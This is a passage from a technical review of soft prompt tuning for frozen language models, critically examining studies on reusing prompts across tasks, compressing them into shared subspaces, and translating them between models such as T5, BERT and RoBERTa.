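With the RTE prompt alone, the frozen model scored 91.34% on RTE, two fewer correct answers out of 277 than ordinary fine-tuning. Either the prompt encoded more than the list of allowed answers, or the model needed very little else to do the task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt isn't guaranteed to learn only the format. They could test this by training the first-stage prompt on shuffled labels. If that prompt preserved the trivia score equally well, the format would be enough to explain the benefit.

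### A format-matched control

A prompt trained on shuffled labels would also work as a control for direct reuse. The experimenter would train it on the same inputs as the source prompt, with the same template, verbalizers, label counts and number of steps. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes similar controls for model training. The strictest one keeps the count of each answer the same but changes exactly half of the labels, so that none of the original pattern survives by chance.

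A prompt could beat the shuffled-label control without carrying a relevant skill, because training on shuffled labels teaches the model to ignore the input, which may itself hurt performance. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), when the label words gave no clue to the task, models tuned on randomized labels did no better than untuned ones, and sometimes did worse. The experimenter therefore also needs a control prompt trained on an unrelated task that has the same answers but requires reading the input, such as yes/no questions about reviews.

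Suppose that T0 scores 55% on RTE without a soft prompt, 68% with the sentiment prompt and 72% with a paraphrase prompt. The paraphrase prompt adds 17 points and the sentiment prompt adds 13, so at most 4 points are evidence of a skill that paraphrase and entailment share. Even those 4 points would be uncertain, because a single score near 70% on RTE's 277 examples has a standard error of about 2.8 points. In Ye and colleagues' actual comparison, the sentiment prompt scored higher.

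The related prompt's lead over the controls should also survive a change in the target's format. For example, in *Models Know Models Best* (2026), the question "Poison causes harm to which of the following?" can require either the letter A or the words "a Tree". A lower score after the change would not count against a shared skill if the related prompt stayed ahead of the controls, because models are sensitive to format even without soft prompts. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) posed the same items in four formats and found that even larger models often succeeded in one format but not in all four. Reporting the best, worst and average template, as *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) does for fine-tuned models, would keep the result from depending on one favorable wording.

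We found no test from 2025 or 2026 of trained soft prompts under changed templates or verbalizers. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review of ways to adapt models, still cites Lester and colleagues' 2021 results as its evidence that soft prompts generalize. The recent transfer test in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* changes the model version instead.

Accuracy alone would not be enough for such a test, since a prompt can raise it by shifting the balance between "yes" and "no". A better measure is how often the ratio of "yes" to "no" is higher for a statement that follows from its text than for one that doesn't. In the example with ratios of 6 and 4, dividing both by 5 raises accuracy but leaves their order correct, so this measure would not change. A prompt that brought out inference skill would have to correct the order of more wrongly ranked pairs than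 the sentiment prompt does.

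## What the prompts of many tasks have in common

Prompts for different tasks may have something in common because the tasks share a skill or an answer format. Suppose a frozen model has a limited set of controls, such as one for answering briefly and another for comparing two texts. Prompt tuning might then mostly be a search for the right settings for these controls, and a few hundred numbers might be enough to specify the prompt for a new task.

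In *Exploring Universal Intrinsic Task Subspace via Prompt Tuning*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for such shared controls in BART Base, a 2019 text-generating model with 139 million weights. They used 120 tasks, including classification, question answering and summarization, with 16 or 32 training examples each.

### Compressing the prompts of 100 tasks

An ordinary prompt in this experiment had 100 tokens, or 76,800 numbers. The researchers cut the count of tuned numbers in three steps:

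1. Train a prompt from scratch for each of 100 tasks.
2. Train an autoencoder on these prompts. Its encoder turns each prompt into a short list of 5 to 250 numbers, and its decoder turns the list back into a full prompt.
3. Discard the encoder and freeze the decoder. For each task, start from a random list and tune only the numbers in it.

With *E* for the encoder, *D* for the decoder and *P* with subscript *k* for the prompt of task *k*, the autoencoder's training minimizes the average over all tasks of

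$$\text{task loss}\big(D(E(P_k))\big) + \alpha\,\|D(E(P_k)) - P_k\|^2$$

The right term penalizes differences between the rebuilt prompt and the original. The left term penalizes poor answers from BART when it uses the rebuilt prompt, so the autoencoder has to keep what matters for the task. Qin and colleagues call the set of prompts that the decoder can produce the intrinsic task subspace. This set is a curved surface because the decoder is nonlinear, and the tuned numbers are coordinates on it.

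The table gives average scores, which combine different metrics for different tasks.

| Tasks behind the autoencoder | Tasks tested | Ordinary prompts | 5 coordinates | 250 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of all kinds | the same 100, with new training examples | 32.6 | 28.1 | 32.0 |
| 100 of all kinds | 20 others | 40.1 | 28.0 | 33.7 |
| 35 non-classification | 42 other non-classification | 28.0 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
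| 35 non-classification | 43 classification | 49.0 | 1.0 | 15.8 |
| 35 classification | 8 other classification | 50.9 | 21.0 | 35.0 |
| 35 classification | 77 non-classification | 25.7 | 0.7 | 7.4 |

Qin and colleagues report that 250 coordinates recovered an average of 97% of the ordinary prompt's score on the 100 seen tasks and 83% on the 20 unseen ones. They calculated the percentage for each task before averaging.

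### Why the unseen tasks matter more

The 97% is weak evidence that the prompts share common controls. Any 100 points fit in a flat space of 99 dimensions, just as any three points lie in a plane, so 250 coordinates can represent 100 prompts that have nothing in common. New training examples for the same tasks don't change this, because the decoder can still produce the old prompts. The same limitation applies to model weights. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) builds an eight-dimensional subspace from one fine-tuned checkpoint per task, which necessarily contains those checkpoints. The paper also builds subspaces that leave out the task under test, which is a more demanding test.

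The decoder had no training on the 20 unseen tasks, so it can only produce good prompts for them by chance or because tasks share something. To measure how much chance could explain, Qin and colleagues also tuned coordinates for decoders with random weights. With enough coordinates, the random decoders also produced effective prompts, which fits Khashabi and colleagues' finding that many different prompts work about equally well for the same task. The trained decoder did much better with far fewer coordinates, and this advantage is the real evidence that the prompts have something in common.

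The 83% figure is harder to interpret because it does not account for what an untrained prompt would score. The scores on the 20 unseen tasks are also noisy. They fall from 28.0 with 5 coordinates to 24.0 with 50, then rise to 33.7 with 250.

Tuning on the target task was essential. When the researchers instead passed ordinary prompts for the 20 unseen tasks through the encoder and the 250-coordinate decoder, the average score fell from 40.1 to 16.6. The surface contains usable prompts for these tasks, but the autoencoder alone couldn't find them.

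It is hard to teach BART a new skill with a few hundred coordinates and a few dozen examples. But the decoder has about 59 million weights of its own, which could contain information that BART lacked and many tasks need. They probably don't contain much, since the 100 tasks had only a few thousand training examples in total.

### How the result depends on the training tasks

A subspace built from classification tasks barely worked for non-classification tasks, and vice versa. With 5 coordinates in a subspace built from non-classification tasks, BART scored 1.0 on classification tasks. Choosing labels at random would score far higher, so BART must rarely have produced an allowed label. This suggests that at least part of what the training tasks contribute is the answer format.

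Qin and colleagues also left one type of task at a time out of the mixed set and tested the subspace on that type. Scores dropped a lot for topic classification, fact checking and entailment, but hardly at all for dialogue and reading comprehension. Qin and colleagues suggest that the types with large drops need unusual skills, though unusual labels could have the same effect. Training on more tasks generally improved scores on unseen ones.

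They also suggest that each coordinate might correspond to one skill of the model, but the method gives individual coordinates no fixed meaning. The decoder first multiplies the coordinates by a matrix, so one could mix the coordinates in any reversible way, adjust the matrix to match, and get exactly the same set of prompts.

The subspace did provide good starting points. Starting ordinary prompt tuning from a 10-coordinate solution raised the score on unseen tasks to 103.4% of the usual one and cut the standard deviation between runs from 4.19 points to 1.65. A trial on BART Large gave similar results overall but worse ones with 5 or 10 coordinates. If larger models needed fewer coordinates to adapt, those results should have been better. Qin and colleagues suspect that the subspace is harder to find in a larger model.

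### Moving a trained change to another starting point

*Task Prompt Vectors* looks for common structure with simple arithmetic. The change that training made to a prompt, its task prompt vector τ, can be added to a different random start:

$$\tau = P_{\text{trained}} - P_{\text{start}}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{other start}} + \lambda\tau$$

The scaling factor λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 and a prompt of one token with three numbers, the calculation might look like this:

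| | Values |
|---|---|
| Start A | 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 |
| Prompt trained from A | 1.2, −0.1, −0.9 |
| Task prompt vector | 1.0, 0.4, −1.0 |
| Start B | −0.3, 0.6, 0.4 |
| B plus the vector | 0.7, 1.0, −0.6 |

The prompt in the last row differs from the trained one by exactly as much as B differs from A, so it will work only if the model tolerates that difference. The next table shows F1 scores for four of the tasks tested, with the original prompt's score before the slash and the moved prompt's score after it.

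| Task | T5 Base | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 85.4 / 85.3 | 89.7 / 89.7 | 86.1 / 86.0 |
| MRPC | 90.8 / 83.0 | 87.7 / 88.1 | 87.5 / 87.4 |
| RTE | 50.3 / 63.4 | 89.7 / 89.4 | 84.3 / 84.3 |
| TREC (question types) | 95.5 / 26.5 | 95.8 / 96.0 | 95.7 / 95.6 |

On Llama and DeepSeek, moving the vector changed scores by at most 0.4 points on each of 13 tasks. On T5 Base, it ruined the TREC prompt. The paper suggests that TREC is harder for T5 Base to learn, but the original T5 prompt did about as well on it as the other two models' prompts. The paper calls TREC the only exception, although the MRPC score also fell by 7.8 points. The GLUE average for T5 Base fell by only 0.5 points because a 13.1-point rise on RTE, where the original training had evidently failed, offset most of the losses on other tasks.

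The success on the larger models may simply be because training moves a prompt much farther than the distance between two random starts. The start would then contribute little to the trained prompt, and replacing it would hardly matter. Comparing the two distances would test this explanation.

### Adding the vectors of two tasks

If another task's vector in the example is (−0.2, 0.8, 0.5), the sum of the two vectors is (0.8, 1.2, −0.5). Adding that to start A gives (1.0, 0.7, −0.4), a single prompt meant to serve both tasks. *Task Prompt Vectors* reports tests of 55 such pairs on T5 Base. Most pairs of two-way classification tasks kept their performance on both tasks, but some sums worked for only one task.

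The paper highlights pairs that kept more than half of the ordinary score on both tasks. That threshold is easy to meet on tasks with only two possible answers. On MRPC, for example, a model could meet it by always answering "paraphrase".

The researchers also used the sums as starting points for six new tasks. These are the F1 scores after training on 100 examples:

| Target | Random start | Better of two single sources | Sum of both vectors |
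|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail (entailment in science) | 75.6 | 87.8 | 88.1 |
| SNLI | 47.6 | 80.8 | 80.3 |
| AG News (topics) | 50.4 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 27.6 | 61.3 | 61.1 |
| IMDB | 89.4 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| SST5 | 83.2 | 93.9 | 91.5 |

The SST5 scores are far higher than prompts usually reach on five-way sentiment, so the test may have used fewer classes. The sum never beat the better single source by more than 0.3 points, but it may still be useful when nobody knows in advance which source is better.

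On the two topic tasks, all of these starting points scored 0 before training on the target, probably because the class names were new. After training on 100 examples, a prompt first trained on the topics of encyclopedia articles led the random start by 33 points on AG News, a benefit that direct reuse would have missed.

### Learning how to combine source prompts

Two other methods learn the combination instead of fixing it in advance. Both use T5 Base and the same six source tasks: MNLI, QNLI, QQP, SST-2, SQuAD and ReCoRD.

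Asai, Salehi and colleagues (2022), in *ATTEMPT*, keep the source prompts fixed and train a new prompt for the target, along with a small network that weights all the prompts separately for each input *X*:

$$P(X) = P_{\text{new}} + \sum_j a_j(X)\,P_j$$

The sum includes the new prompt, and the weights *a* add up to 1. The network tends to give high weights to related sources, such as SST-2 for restaurant and shop reviews. With only the old prompts in the sum, accuracy on BoolQ fell from 77.1% to 50.9%, below the roughly 62% that always answering "yes" would give. Weighted averages of six prompts evidently cover far less than a decoder trained on 100.

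Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Prompt Tuning Enables Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, train one shared prompt matrix *P*\* and let each task rescale its rows and columns. The number in row *i* and column *j* of task *k*'s prompt is

$$P_k[i,j] = P^*[i,j]\; u_k[i]\; v_k[j]$$

The shared matrix has 76,800 numbers, while *u* and *v* together have only 868 per task. During source training, the rescaled prompts learn to reproduce the outputs of prompts trained separately for each task.

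On five SuperGLUE tasks that were not among the sources, tuning everything gave an average of 74.1, and tuning only the 868 numbers, with the shared matrix frozen, gave 71.3. Like Qin and colleagues' result, this suggests that tuning a few hundred numbers can achieve most of the performance of tuning everything once other tasks have supplied the rest of the prompt.

The difference between seen and unseen tasks matters here too. With 32 target examples, the shared prompt raised the GLUE average from 55.1 to 71.7. But four of the eight GLUE tasks were also source tasks, so the prompt had already been trained on their full datasets. Averaging the published scores gives a gain of 28.0 points on those four tasks and 5.3 on the other four.

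Even the unseen tasks may have been familiar to the model. Asai and colleagues could not get good results from the T5 release that Lester and colleagues had used, so they switched to the original T5, whose pretraining included labelled GLUE and SuperGLUE data. A prompt for that model may bring out an ability it learned directly from those labels.

### Whether the advantage lasts

In *Efficient Prompt Tuning by Multi-Space Projection and Prompt Fusion*, Lan, Yang and colleagues (2024) report a much stronger baseline for T5 Base. Their own method, EPT, combines a shorter prompt with small trained corrections to the input embeddings and needs no source tasks.

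| Method | Uses source tasks | GLUE | SuperGLUE (five tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from scratch, earlier baseline | no | 72.2 | 57.8 |
| Prompts from scratch, Lan and colleagues | no | 84.3 | 67.3 |
| ATTEMPT | yes | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Multitask Prompt Tuning | yes | 85.6 | 74.1 |
| EPT | no | 86.8 | 77.5 |

Against the stronger baseline, Multitask Prompt Tuning gains 1.3 points on GLUE instead of 13.4, and 6.8 on SuperGLUE instead of 16.3. ATTEMPT does slightly worse than that baseline on GLUE. As with transfer from a single source, much of the apparent benefit came from comparing it with poorly trained prompts.

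Lan and colleagues also compared these methods on T5 Small, Base and Large, using BoolQ and MultiRC, a reading task. Scores rose with model size, and on T5 Large EPT did better than both methods that use source tasks. The largest model tested had 770 million weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether combined source prompts still help on larger models.

Results on the 3-billion-weight T5 suggest that EPT has a smaller advantage over prompts trained from scratch when the model is larger. On BoolQ, prompts trained from scratch scored 70.7 with T5 Base and 87.0 with the larger model, while EPT's lead over them shrank from 10.8 points to 0.9. On MultiRC, its lead shrank from 7.5 points to 2.8.

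## Translating a prompt into another model's embedding space

The experiments so far moved prompts between tasks on the same frozen model. If a prompt also worked on other models, people could train it with less compute on a small model and use it on a large one, or keep it when a newer model replaces the old one. Moving a prompt between models also helps show what it contains, because whatever still works on the second model can't depend on the exact weights of the first.

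A soft prompt copied unchanged into another model works poorly, even when the two models have the same embedding width. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (Wu, Wu and Mou, 2023) tested this with prompts trained for recalling facts. A prompt trained on BERT Base got 0.11% of the answers right on RoBERTa Base, compared with 46% for a prompt trained on RoBERTa Base itself. The best of four such copies, from BERT Large to RoBERTa Large, got 6.3%.

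Methods for translating a prompt differ in what they learn from the target model. If a method trains on labelled examples in the target model, the translation itself may learn the task. A method that uses only the two models' embedding tables can't learn the task this way, but it has much less information to work with.

### A projector trained on one task

The two-layer projector of Su and colleagues treats the 100 vectors of a RoBERTa Large prompt as one long list *P* and computes

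$$\tilde{P} = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 P + b_1) + b_2$$

The function σ leaves positive numbers as they are and shrinks negative ones. The output is another long list, which they cut into 100 vectors for T5 XXL. They tried two ways of training the projector:

- **Distance minimizing** brings the output as close as possible to a prompt already trained on T5 XXL for the same task.
- **Task tuning** puts the output in front of labelled examples in T5 XXL and adjusts the projector until the right answers become more probable.

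The researchers trained each projector on a single task, either laptop reviews or MNLI. They passed RoBERTa's prompts for other tasks through it and tested the output prompts on T5 XXL without further training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Target task | Random prompt | Laptop projector, distance | Laptop projector, task tuning | MNLI projector, distance | MNLI projector, task tuning | Prompt trained on target |
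|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 19.8 | 76.6 | 80.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 76.6 |
| SST-2 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 89.3 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 97.4 |
| Restaurant | 17.0 | 17.5 | 85.7 | 18.3 | 17.0 | 88.1 |
| MNLI | 31.8 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| QNLI | 49.3 | 48.1 | 50.7 | 49.0 | 82.7 | 95.2 |
| SNLI | 31.9 | 32.8 | 33.6 | 32.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 |
| QQP | 36.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 90.0 |

Distance minimizing matched the ordinary prompt on the training task but failed on every other task. A single task gives the projector only one example of where to map a prompt, which provides almost no information about where to map prompts for other tasks.

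Task tuning did much better, but only on tasks of the same type as the training task. The projector trained on laptop reviews closed 83% of the gap on SST-2 and 97% on restaurant reviews, but stayed at chance on entailment. The projector trained on MNLI closed 92% of the gap on SNLI and 73% on QNLI, but stayed at chance on sentiment.

### Whether the projector supplies the ability

The RoBERTa prompt may have contributed nothing to these results. Task tuning on laptop reviews may have produced a projector that outputs much the same sentiment prompt for any input. Sentiment prompts for T5 XXL generally work on each other's tasks, so such a projector would score well on SST-2 and at chance on MNLI, as this one did.

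The projector has ample capacity for this. Its hidden layer has 768 units, and Su and colleagues give both models an embedding width of 1,024, so the two matrices contain 2 × 768 × 102,400 parameters, or about 157 million. That is more parameters than BERT Base has, and about 1,500 times as many as the prompt being translated. The list *b*₂ alone has enough entries to store a complete prompt for T5 XXL.

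(A width of 1,024 also suggests that this T5 XXL was the original release, whose pretraining included labelled GLUE data. If so, the target model had already practised SST-2, MNLI and QNLI.)

Two controls would test this explanation. One passes a random prompt through the laptop projector and tests the result on SST-2. The other does the same with RoBERTa's MNLI prompt. If either scored near 89%, the projector would explain the translation's success. Su and colleagues report neither control. They fed their random prompts into T5 XXL without a projector and tested the translated MNLI prompt only on MNLI.

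Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, used controls of this kind in a small study that translated a model's internal activations instead of soft prompts. He trained a projector between Qwen2-0.5B and Phi-3-mini and inserted the translated activations for a question into Phi-3-mini as it generated text. The text matched the right question in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%). It never did when he inserted the activations for a different question, so the effect depended on the projector's input.

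The neuron-overlap figures for Su and colleagues' projector are inconclusive. For sentiment tasks other than laptop reviews, translated prompts overlapped by an average of 51.0% with the prompts trained for the same tasks on T5 XXL. Two prompts trained directly on T5 XXL overlap by 52.7% if they are for different tasks of the same type, and by 62.0% if they are for the same task. So the translated SST-2 prompt may resemble sentiment prompts in general more than SST-2 prompts in particular. However, the translated laptop prompt worked very well with an overlap of only 52.4%.

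Other pairs of models provide better evidence that the source prompt matters. Between RoBERTa Base and RoBERTa Large, a projector trained only on MNLI raised accuracy on SST-2 from 50.2% to 76.1%, about as high as a projector trained on two sentiment tasks (76.2%). Between T5 Base and T5 XXL, the MNLI projector raised it from 49.0% to 70.0%. These projectors were trained without sentiment examples, so the information about sentiment may well have come from the source prompts.

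That evidence is also fragile. Two versions of the MNLI projector from BERT Base to RoBERTa Base scored 70.4% and 52.0% on SST-2, though they differed only in a final step to standardize the size of the numbers. An MNLI prompt sent through the same projector might also have done equally well on SST-2.

Translated prompts also served as starting points for further tuning. On SST-2, a prompt that failed before tuning sped up training almost as much as one that worked. The prompt from the laptop-review projector initially scored 89.3% and matched ordinary prompt tuning 19 times faster than a random start did. The prompt from the MNLI projector initially scored 48.8%, no better than chance, but was still 18 times faster than a random start. Both reached 97.4% after tuning. Faster training is therefore poor evidence that translation transferred an ability. On QNLI, the speedup was 20 times with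 the MNLI projector but only 1.1 times with the laptop-review projector.

### Recycling a prompt through the vocabulary

Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts*, avoided the problem by building the translator from the two models' embedding tables alone, without any task data. They wanted to keep old prompts usable after a model update without retraining them. Both models have vectors for words such as "good" and "film", and these pairs of vectors show how one space corresponds to the other.

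Put the source model's word vectors into a matrix *V*ₛ, one word per row, and the target model's vectors for the same words into *V*ₜ. The linear-map method looks for a matrix *Y* that turns the first into the second, then applies it to the prompt:

$$V_s Y \approx V_t, \qquad P_t = P_s Y$$

The linear-combination method writes each prompt vector as a weighted sum of source words, then takes the same sum of target words:

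$$X V_s = P_s, \qquad P_t = X V_t$$

Suppose both models have an embedding width of two and share two words:

| | Source model | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| good | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| film | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| prompt vector | (3, −1) | ? |

The matrix that maps "good" and "film" to their embeddings in the target model has rows (0, 2) and (1, 0). It doubles the first coordinate and then swaps the two. Applying it to the prompt vector (3, −1) gives 3 × (0, 2) − 1 × (1, 0) = (−1, 6).

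For the other method, the prompt vector is twice "good" minus "film", since 2 × (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (3, −1). The same combination with the target model's embeddings is 2 × (0, 4) − (1, 2), which is again (−1, 6).

The agreement is no accident. With thousands of words and an embedding width of 768, no matrix *Y* fits all the words exactly, so the researchers took the one with the smallest squared error. With *V*ₛ⁺ for the pseudo-inverse of *V*ₛ, that matrix is *V*ₛ⁺*V*ₜ. In the linear-combination method, many different weights *X* reproduce the prompt exactly, and a standard solver picks the smallest, *P*ₛ*V*ₛ⁺. Both methods then give

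$$P_t = P_s V_s^{+} V_t$$

The paper treats them as separate methods, but its results fit this derivation. In every setting, the two methods differed by at most one in the number of prompts that beat a given baseline. Another variant, which replaces *Y* with a small neural network, did better between models of the same size.

All of these methods assume that a map fitted to word embeddings also works for soft prompts. Trained prompts tend to have large values, so they may lie far from the word embeddings. The newer *PromptEmbedder* (2026) also links two models by a linear projection, but it builds each soft token as a weighted average of word embeddings, which keeps the token within their range.

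Lester and colleagues tried something similar. Like Khashabi and colleagues, they penalized prompts for moving away from a written description of the task. The penalty made little difference to how often a recycled prompt beat the model without a prompt, and average accuracy was lower, at 63.9% against 69.2%.

### What counts as a recycled prompt

The researchers used T5 Base and T5 Large and pretrained two more copies of T5 Base from different random starts. They fitted the maps on 4,000 English word pieces, leaving out the 1,000 most frequent because their positions tend to vary between training runs. The table shows accuracy for source prompts that started from class labels and trained for 2,000 steps. "Retuned" means a new prompt trained on the target model. The last column is the share of the gap between random and retuned prompts that recycling closed.

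| Target model | Task | No prompt | Random prompt | Recycled prompt | Retuned prompt | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SST-2 | 59.2 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 92.3 | 23% |
| Base | IMDB | 65.6 | 62.8 | 67.1 | 94.2 | 14% |
| Large | SST-2 | 75.0 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 95.5 | −5% |
| Large | IMDB | 77.2 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 96.1 | −5% |

Recycled prompts transferred a little useful information on T5 Base, but on T5 Large they did slightly worse on average than random prompts. Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points for SST-2 on T5 Base.

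The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that the best settings "successfully recycle 88.9% of prompts". This figure includes any recycled prompt that makes the target model perform even slightly better than it does with no prompt. The next table shows how often recycled prompts beat each baseline, across all recycling methods and several ways of training the source prompt.

| Direction | Task | Beat no prompt | Beat the average random prompt |
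|---|---|---|---|
| Base to Base | SST-2 | 44.4% | 54.9% |
| Base to Base | IMDB | 44.4% | 65.4% |
| Base to Large | SST-2 | 64.2% | 75.3% |
| Base to Large | IMDB | 88.9% | 51.8% |
| Large to Base | SST-2 | 49.4% | 75.3% |
| Large to Base | IMDB | 48.2% | 61.7% |

The 88.9% comes from IMDB on T5 Large, where having no prompt is an unusually weak baseline. Random prompts averaged 81.0% there, 3.8 points more than no prompt. Only 51.8% of the recycled prompts beat that average, and about half of random prompts would too, so by this measure the setting with the headline result shows no transfer. For SST-2 on the same model, random prompts did worse than no prompt, and more recycled prompts beat the random average than beat no prompt.

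The source prompt's starting point also mattered. On SST-2, recycled prompts beat the average random prompt in 67% of cases if they had been initialized from class labels, but in only 47% if they had been initialized from random numbers. Starting from real words may keep a prompt in the part of the embedding space where a word-based map is more accurate.

Recycled prompts also became less reliable as the source prompt trained for longer, from 2,000 to 20,000 steps. By 2,000 steps, the source prompts were already within 2.25% of their best performance. After that, accuracy stagnated while the loss on validation examples rose, which suggests that the model was growing more confident in its wrong answers. The researchers conclude that the extra training fits the prompt to quirks of the source model. This is evidence that a prompt contains both information about its task and adjustments to one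 model, and that longer training mostly adds adjustments.

### Ranking answers and generating them

All the recycling scores above depend on a lenient reading of the model's output. Like Su and colleagues, the researchers took the most probable verbalizer as the model's answer, even if the model would have written something else.

Suppose that after a favorable review, the model gives a full stop a probability of 0.7, "positive" 0.002 and "negative" 0.001. Ranking only the two verbalizers gives the correct answer, "positive". If the model writes its own answer, it produces a full stop and scores zero.

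The recycled prompts behaved much like this example. With free generation, they scored 0% because T5 produced no valid labels and often wrote just a full stop. A prompt trained on the target model gets it to write "positive" or "negative", but the translated prompts did not. With ranking, the experimenter supplies the allowed answers, so the prompt doesn't have to get the model to produce them. For the same reason, Su and colleagues' scores aren't evidence that translated prompts control the output either.

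To get valid labels from recycled prompts, Lester and colleagues trained a separate control prompt on the target model to answer "positive" or "negative" at random after any piece of web text, which took only 500 steps. They then combined it with a recycled prompt by adding the two or placing them end to end. T5 now wrote valid labels, though it mostly repeated one of them. When it gave the other label, it was always right. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but the result suggests that the recycled prompt still held information about sentiment that did not show up in free generation.

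A second limit is that recycling worked only where the target model without a prompt already beat the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer. The researchers found this when they also tried QQP and ReCoRD. On QQP, the T5 Base models scored between 62.3% and 63.2%, while always answering "unique" gives 63.2%. On ReCoRD, they scored 21.5% to 22.8%, while guessing gives 14.7%. But that lead came from a tendency to pick short answers, which are correct slightly more often, and it disappeared once the researchers corrected for length.

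This fits the idea that a recycled prompt can strengthen an ability but not supply one, though it doesn't show that T5 Base lacked the ability to recognize paraphrases. Vu and colleagues' prompts trained from scratch on T5 Base did well on GLUE, which includes QQP, so a prompt made for the model can probably bring that ability out, even though the recycled prompt did not. Recycling therefore seems to need an ability that is already easy to bring out, not just one that exists somewhere in the weights. The evidence for this is limited to two tasks from early trials, for which the recycling paper gives no recycled scores.

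### Matching similarities to anchor words

Wu and colleagues also relied on shared words but described the prompt by its similarity to them. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take the words that both models have in their vocabularies as anchors.
2. For each vector *v* in the source prompt, compute its cosine similarity to every anchor in the source model. Keep the 8,192 highest values and set the rest to zero.
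3. Start with a random vector in the target model and compute its similarities to the same anchors there. Adjust it by gradient descent until the two lists of similarities point in nearly the same direction.
4. Repeat this for every vector in the prompt, then rescale the results to the mean and spread of the target model's word embeddings.

With *a*₁ to *a*ₖ for the anchors, the description of a vector and the aim of the search are

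$$r(v) = \big(\cos(v, a_1), \ldots, \cos(v, a_k)\big), \qquad \max_{v_t} \cos\big(r_s(v_s),\, r_t(v_t)\big)$$

Cosines don't change when a space is rotated or its columns are reordered, so the method would undo the kind of column shuffle that makes a copied prompt useless. Cosines also don't depend on vector length, so the last step has to restore the scale. The search needs no task examples and no pass through the target model's layers.

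The main test was LAMA, a set of facts sorted into 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth. For each relation, the researchers trained a five-token prompt on the source model and translated it. The target model had to fill a blank with the right word from its whole vocabulary, such as "Florence" for Dante's place of birth. This is a stricter test than ranking two verbalizers, and random prompts scored 0.00% on every model. It is still easier than free generation, because the model fills only one blank.

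The table gives accuracy in percent, with a dash where the target was also a source. ALBERT is a much smaller model that reuses the same weights in all its layers.

| Source of the prompt | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa Base | RoBERTa Large | ALBERT Base | ALBERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 30.6 | 32.2 | 20.5 | 23.6 | 18.6 | 24.4 |
| BERT Base | – | 31.4 | 17.7 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 16.8 |
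| RoBERTa Base | 31.3 | 27.5 | – | 25.1 | 26.1 | 24.7 |
| BERT Large | 26.8 | – | 7.6 | 16.9 | 15.1 | 13.4 |
| RoBERTa Large | 3.8 | 12.5 | 3.6 | – | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| BERT Base and RoBERTa Base | – | 32.8 | – | 25.3 | 27.1 | 26.5 |
| Trained on target | 50.6 | 52.0 | 46.2 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 43.8 |

RoBERTa Base's prompts recovered about half to three fifths of the score of prompts trained on the target model. Since random prompts scored nothing, this is much clearer evidence of transfer than the recycling results. Part of the recovered score could still come from prompts that only lead the model to give the right kind of answer. A prompt that made the model name a common city would get some birthplaces right without helping it recall any.

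When Wu and colleagues encoded a prompt and searched for it again in the same model, accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Most of the accuracy lost in transfer between models must therefore come from differences between their embedding spaces, or from parts of the prompt that only suit the first model.

Prompts from RoBERTa Base beat handwritten ones on four of five targets, but prompts from BERT Base did so on only one of five, although the paper states that prompts from both models beat handwritten ones. The anchor method beat a neural projector in 15 of 20 pairings. That projector was trained only on shared words, as in recycling, so the comparison doesn't cover the task-tuned projector of Su and colleagues.

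Combining several source models means searching for the vector that best matches all their descriptions at once. Together, BERT Base and RoBERTa Base beat the better of the two by 0.2 to 1.8 points on the four remaining targets, and beat the handwritten prompts on all four. BERT Base and BERT Large together reached 27.6% on RoBERTa Base, compared with 17.7% and 7.6% separately. *Carrying a soft prompt from one model to another*, an essay on the method for general readers, explains the gain this way: if two models' prompts share what the task needs but differ in their other details, matching both will favor the shared part.

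Wu and colleagues also moved prompts for two classification tasks to RoBERTa Large. On SST-2, the prompt from RoBERTa Base scored 84.6%, compared with 70.0% for a handwritten prompt and 90.9% for one trained directly on RoBERTa Large. On DBpedia, which has 14 topics, the scores were 80.8%, 72.3% and 84.9%, respectively. The paper gives no random-prompt scores for these tasks.

The method did badly in a later test on a larger model. In *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the method to move prompts from a two-layer distilled version of Llama-2 7B to the full model. On SST-2, the translated prompt scored 62.4%, above the 55.3% from copying the prompt unchanged but well below the 78.7% that Llama-2 reached with no prompt. Translated prompts also did worse than no prompt on the three other tasks for which they give both scores.

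Wang and colleagues ran this test to show the advantage of their own method, and the conditions may not have suited the anchor method. Their prompts had 100 tokens by default, while Wu and colleagues got their best results with five and slightly worse ones with ten. The source model was also very weak. Still, the test is a reason not to assume that results on BERT and RoBERTa extend to models with several billion weights.

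### From small to large and from large to small

Prompt transfer is most useful from a small model to a large one, because training on the small model saves the most. The two studies that varied the size of the source model had conflicting results on whether this is also the easier direction.

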